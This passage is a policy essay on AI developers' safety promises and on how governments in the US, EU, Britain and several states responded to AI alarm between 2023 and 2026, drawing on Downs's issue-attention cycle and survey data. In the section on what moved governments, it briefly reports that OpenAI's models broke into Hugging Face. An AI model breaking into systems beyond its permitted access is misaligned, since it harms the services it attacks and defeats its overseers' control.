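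Even if METR is honest, outsiders can't check the redacted evidence for mistakes. The physicist Harold Lewis and his colleagues considered the Reactor Safety Study honest, but because they had its data and methods, they could show that its error bands were too narrow. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. He suggested that Congress ask for the full version. A second evaluator with the same access and a duty of secrecy would also help, since it could look for mistakes without revealing anything to competitors.

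### Does competition make companies promise too much?

The record is short, but the promises that developers kept tend to be the cheaper ones:

| Promise | What keeping it requires | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories: publish a framework by February 2025 | Writing a document | Most did, some of them late |
| Anthropic: stricter safeguards against biological and chemical misuse | Classifiers, at what Anthropic called a reasonable cost | In place since May 2025, with an eleven-month gap |
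| Anthropic: a Risk Report every three to six months | Staff time and some embarrassment | Kept so far |
| OpenAI: 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 for one safety team | Computing power that other teams wanted | Reportedly never close; team dissolved after ten months |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Possibly losing its place among the leaders | Withdrawn in February 2026 |

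Competition could produce this pattern in two ways. It rewards a company for making an impressive promise early, when employees, customers and governments are deciding whom to trust. Later it makes the promise harder to keep, because every month of delay helps a rival. Anthropic had hoped that the first effect would start a "race to the top", in which developers copied each other's safeguards. This happened to some extent, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

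In van Lente's promise-requirement cycles, people turn a general promise into specific requirements and then measure progress against them. Anthropic postponed part of that step. It defined the early safety levels in detail and left the later ones largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. The company could therefore make a very large promise in 2023 without knowing what keeping it would require. When it later understood the requirements better, some looked impossible for one company to meet, and it revised the promise. Gene therapy's promoters had also promised results that depended on vectors nobody yet knew how to make.

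The main evidence that competition weakened these promises comes from the companies themselves, for whom blaming rivals sounds better than admitting a change of heart. Ignorance might explain as much as competition does. Nobody in 2023 knew how hard it would be to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a company with no rivals would have had the same difficulty. Anthropic had also expected governments to act by the time its models became dangerous, so part of its mistake was misjudging politics.

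Developers facing similar competition can also make different choices. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares and competing for the same customers. If competition alone determined which company slowed down, it should have been the one with less to lose, and it's not obvious that this was OpenAI.

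A company can make a firm promise that depends on its rivals if it names the rivals, the precaution and the evidence that would count. "We will pause for three months if these two companies do, and an outside evaluator may confirm it" would be much harder to evade than a general pledge to be responsible, and it would not require any company to fall behind. Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman partly agreed, but neither offered terms that specific.

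## How governments have responded to AI hype and AI warnings since 2023

A developer that keeps an expensive safety promise may fall behind a competitor that doesn't, but a government can impose the same rule on both. Since 2023 governments have announced rules for the most capable AI systems, repealed or postponed several of them, and in one case forced a company to withdraw its two newest models. Officials explained most of these decisions in public, so we can compare their reasons with what had just happened in AI and with the other pressures they faced.

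### The issue-attention cycle

Anthony Downs, an American economist, thought that public alarm about a problem usually fades before anyone solves it. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A problem exists and worries some experts, but the public pays little attention.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
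3. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices, often from those who benefit from things as they are.
4. Discouraged, threatened or bored, people lose interest, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but agencies and programmes set up at the peak usually survive and still have some effect.

Unlike Gartner's curve, Downs's cycle tracks alarm, which fades because the remedy is burdensome, even if the danger has not shrunk. For AI, the cycle predicts that governments would promise most soon after the alarm began and retreat as the burden of regulation became clear, but that some of the institutions they created would remain.

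Downs relied on his own observations, but Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In almost every policy area, this activity had a clear peak decade, during or just after the peak of public concern. In the five areas that allowed a comparison, activity was on average 66% greater after the peak decade than before it. This supports Downs's account of what survives after public attention fades, though reorganising an agency is not the same as changing a policy. Peters and Hogwood also note that Downs did not make clear whether people discover the cost of solving a problem before or after the government acts. The order matters because an agency that already exists by then has staff and clients who will defend it.

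Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle. These problems don't hurt most people much, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and have no exciting qualities or have lost them. The first two conditions fit AI fairly well, since most people have not been badly harmed by it and many use it or own shares in it. But AI keeps producing exciting news, so by Downs's criteria it may hold attention longer than most problems.

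### The alarm of 2023

ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023 worried politicians as well as the public. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order whose first principle was that AI "must be safe and secure". It used a Korean War defence law to require developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and share the results of its safety tests. Companies' commitments at the White House in July had been voluntary. Developers still did not need permission to release a model. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to his worries.

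Two days later Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The week before, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had said that in the most extreme cases humanity might lose control of AI. He also said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because it was hard to write sensible laws for something nobody fully understood. He set up an institute to test models instead. Sunak's warning was grave, but he showed little of the confidence in a quick solution that Downs expected at this stage.

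### Europe and California count the cost

The European Union had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and added rules for general-purpose models while alarm about AI was at its height. But in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted developers of such models to regulate themselves. Days after negotiators agreed on the law, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that Europe would "regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent". The French developer Mistral had lobbied against strict rules. The Act still passed and came into force in stages from August 2024.

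In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI Act. A European Commission spokesman said there would be none, but in November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that simpler rules would help European firms compete. It left in place the safety obligations for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The proposed delay would therefore mostly affect rules about present harms rather than those about catastrophic risk.

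California's SB 1047 was the most ambitious American AI bill of the period. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors every year, and the state could have sued them over catastrophes. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and several leading Democrats in Congress opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom said he had to weigh "demonstrable" risks against "hypothetical" ones, and he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that it covered only the most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

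Newsom's objection to the size threshold was reasonable, although a law that covers only some dangerous models can still be better than no law. His reasons match what the bill's opponents were telling him, so it's impossible to tell from those reasons whether the argument or the lobbying persuaded him.

### The American reversal

Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order and did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order revoking policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation", according to the text published by Counsel Stack.

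In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Willard Libby of the Atomic Energy Commission had given a similar warning about nuclear power in 1955. Vance also said that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He was discounting warnings because of who gave them, as many critics of AI companies do.

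About 60 countries signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. A British government spokesperson complained that it was vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security, which is nearly the opposite of Vance's complaint. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The summits' names also changed, from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in Delhi in February 2026.

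In July 2025 Trump promised to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", CIO Dive reported. But that month the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so Republican senators did not object to all regulation.

### Officials and the disappointment of August 2025

Two days after OpenAI's awkward launch of GPT-5, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took his main point to be that nobody need fear a single dominant model. The full post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced, does not mention GPT-5 or claim that progress had stalled, though many people have since cited it as an official verdict on GPT-5. Sacks praised "strong improvement" across the leading companies. He argued that people who feared a rapid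 take-off had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others behind, but the leading models were staying close together and overtaking each other. He also called predictions of mass unemployment "as overhyped as AGI itself" and conceded that the race could change.

A close race in August 2025 was weak evidence against these warnings. *AI 2027*, the best-known of them, placed the take-off in 2027, and the race would have looked much the same in 2025 whether one company was going to break away in 2027 or none ever was. Sacks's argument also does not apply to warnings about misuse. The danger may be greater if five companies have models that can help make a weapon than if only one does.

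Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI policy, responded directly to the disappointment, writing after the launch that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". One product could not prove that, especially one slightly ahead of the trend in METR's measurements.

Sacks later criticised the people giving the warnings. In November he blamed dislike of AI on a rich "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Roytburg's *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, Fortune (2026) reported.

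### Washington returns to the subject in 2026

Soon after Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the model's ability to find software flaws. "This new Anthropic model is very powerful," Bessent said afterwards. *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) also quotes Vance, 15 months after his speech in Paris, saying that the administration wanted innovation but also "to make sure that we're protecting people".

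Officials drafted an order under which developers could show the government new models before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gives another explanation from some people familiar with the plans, who said that several technology executives could not attend.

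Twelve days later he signed a very similar order without a public ceremony. The main reported change was that the government would have up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". That release may come well before the public gets the model.

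One clause rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing. The law firm King & Spalding quotes a White House post that denied the government was overseeing models at all and said "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. PPC Land (2026) compares the order with the Biden order that Trump had revoked. The orders are similar, but Biden's required developers to report test results, while Trump's invited them to provide the model itself.

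On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign citizen, including its own employees, access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, had complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" a year earlier, when he renamed the American AI Safety Institute.

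The government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. Customers regained access the next day. Meanwhile, officials had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

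Critics with different politics concluded that the supposedly voluntary order had become involuntary licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument, as did the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which added that officials had reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August without publishing it. Officials were still refusing to release information about it in early November. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "arbitrary" but noted that Anthropic itself thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

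The public can't tell from this episode whether Fable 5 was unsafe. The government had not published its letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) analysed it, and Anthropic said only that the letter cited national security. The administration had also been in a dispute with Anthropic for months over the company's limits on military use of its models, and some observers suspected retaliation. The request to OpenAI, which was not in that dispute, is some evidence against retaliation, though a request is milder than an order. Whatever the reason, companies learned that the government could switch off a model without warning. Fortune (2026) noted that this risk could have hindered Anthropic's plans to sell shares, which gave the company a strong incentive to cooperate.

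### State laws and the Paris Call

While federal policy changed direction, three large states passed laws for developers of the most capable models:

| Law | Signed | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
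| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

California and New York both weakened their AI safety proposals before making them law. In California, Governor Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law required developers to disclose their precautions but left out the earlier bill's audits and shutdown requirement. New York's legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the governor cut the maximum to $1 million before signing the bill. A political fund with more than $100 million, backed by technology investors, later campaigned against one of the New York bill's sponsors.

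Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but Illinois still went further than California or New York. Its audits could show whether companies follow their published frameworks, if auditors get real access and can publish unwelcome findings. Nobody will know how well the audits work until at least 2028.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, signed the Bletchley declaration but not the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta did not. The Paris Call was as vague as the Bletchley declaration. Its signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

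### The NSA's request

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the codes that protect things such as bank payments and private messages. The agency reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

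On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody could assume that such discoveries would stay within one country or a few companies.

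Outsiders can't test the assurance in the statement without details that might help an attacker. Waymo, by contrast, could publish its crash data without making its cars more dangerous. Secrecy may well be justified here, but it leaves the public relying on two companies that sell AI and an agency that both breaks and protects codes.

### What moved governments?

Downs's cycle describes the years from 2023 to 2025 fairly well. Governments raised the alarm, then focused on the cost of acting on it. The institutes founded at the peak of alarm also survived under new names, and Britain's was ready to test Mythos Preview in 2026. But the alarm returned before it had faded much. Downs allows for interest in an old problem to return, but he gives no way to predict when.

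Officials, including Trump, Vance and Macron, often cited AI's promised benefits and the fear of losing a race when they weakened or delayed rules. But party control explains Trump's repeal of Biden's order in January 2025 equally well, since he had already promised it. It can't explain May and June 2026, when Trump rejected an order and then signed nearly the same text. If his stated worry about China was decisive, it seems to have shortened the government's review without preventing it. Fear of a race can also lead to stricter controls, since an official who thinks AI will decide a contest with China has reason both to spare American developers any delay and to keep their best models away from foreigners.

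The idea that disappointment makes rules seem unnecessary has less support. Krishnan made this argument, but the White House had adopted its policy seven months before GPT-5 came out. California and New York passed their laws within five months of the launch. The European Commission proposed its delay in the same period, but for reasons it and European companies had been discussing since before August. Disappointment may have made the administration's position easier to defend, but no government clearly changed a rule because of it.

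Demonstrated abilities best explain the federal actions of 2026. The administration had dismissed general warnings for more than a year, then responded within weeks to a model that could find flaws in banks' software. The European Union, with very different politics, reacted to the same model. The day before Trump signed his order, the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land. But politicians acted in 2023 before any major incident, so demonstrations are not always necessary. A rule that follows an incident is also not necessarily a response to it. Illinois enacted its law in the month that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but the state's regular legislative session ends in May, so legislators had almost certainly voted before the break-in.

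Security interests would explain the same events about equally well. The June order, the export controls and the NSA's request all concerned matters that existing agencies handle, such as hacking, codes and foreign access. The June order does not address AI escaping human control or chatbots harming children. A demonstration may therefore prompt a government to act mainly when an agency already handles the danger it shows. The Brennan Center (2026) saw the order as a compromise between the administration's dislike of regulation and its recognition that it could not ignore national security risks.

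Officials heard about Mythos's abilities and the cryptographic weaknesses from companies with an interest in how the government responded. But they did not have to take the companies' word for everything, because specialists can test a model or check a claimed flaw. Newsom's distinction between demonstrable and hypothetical risks also favors warnings that someone can verify. This is sensible, but it could leave a government unprepared for a danger that becomes apparent only when it is too late.

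### What the public wants

Public opinion may limit how governments respond to AI hype and warnings. The best international evidence comes from a survey by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they questioned 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In every country, average agreement that AI requires regulation was well above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Majority support for rules had evidently continued after the disappointment of August 2025.

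People who saw AI mainly as a risk were about 0.6 points more supportive of regulation than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity, after adjusting for country, age, education and other attitudes. Trust in technology companies made little difference. People who trusted the companies most were 0.13 points more supportive than those who trusted them least, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second analysis, which compared supporters with everyone else, the link was also positive, and clearer. So distrust of the companies does not seem to create support for regulation by itself. Distrustful people tended to see AI as riskier, but trust in the companies had almost no correlation with support for regulation even before any adjustment.

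Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI's harms or to strengthen innovation, put either governments or technology companies in charge of developing the rules, and applied either nationally or internationally. The survey combined these features at random, so people's choices show how much each one mattered. The published figures imply that when the two proposals had different aims, people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time. The figure was about 69% in Britain and 65% in the United States, but only 51% in China, where the preference could be due to chance. Respondents also slightly preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, though Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

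The American result is awkward for an administration that has put innovation first, and left-right ideology made no difference to whether people preferred safety. But the survey was conducted only once, so it can't show whether warnings or incidents change people's minds. Respondents who chose safety also gave up only "technological innovation" in the abstract, not a job, a cheaper service or a model they used every day. Downs expected concrete losses like these to wear down support.
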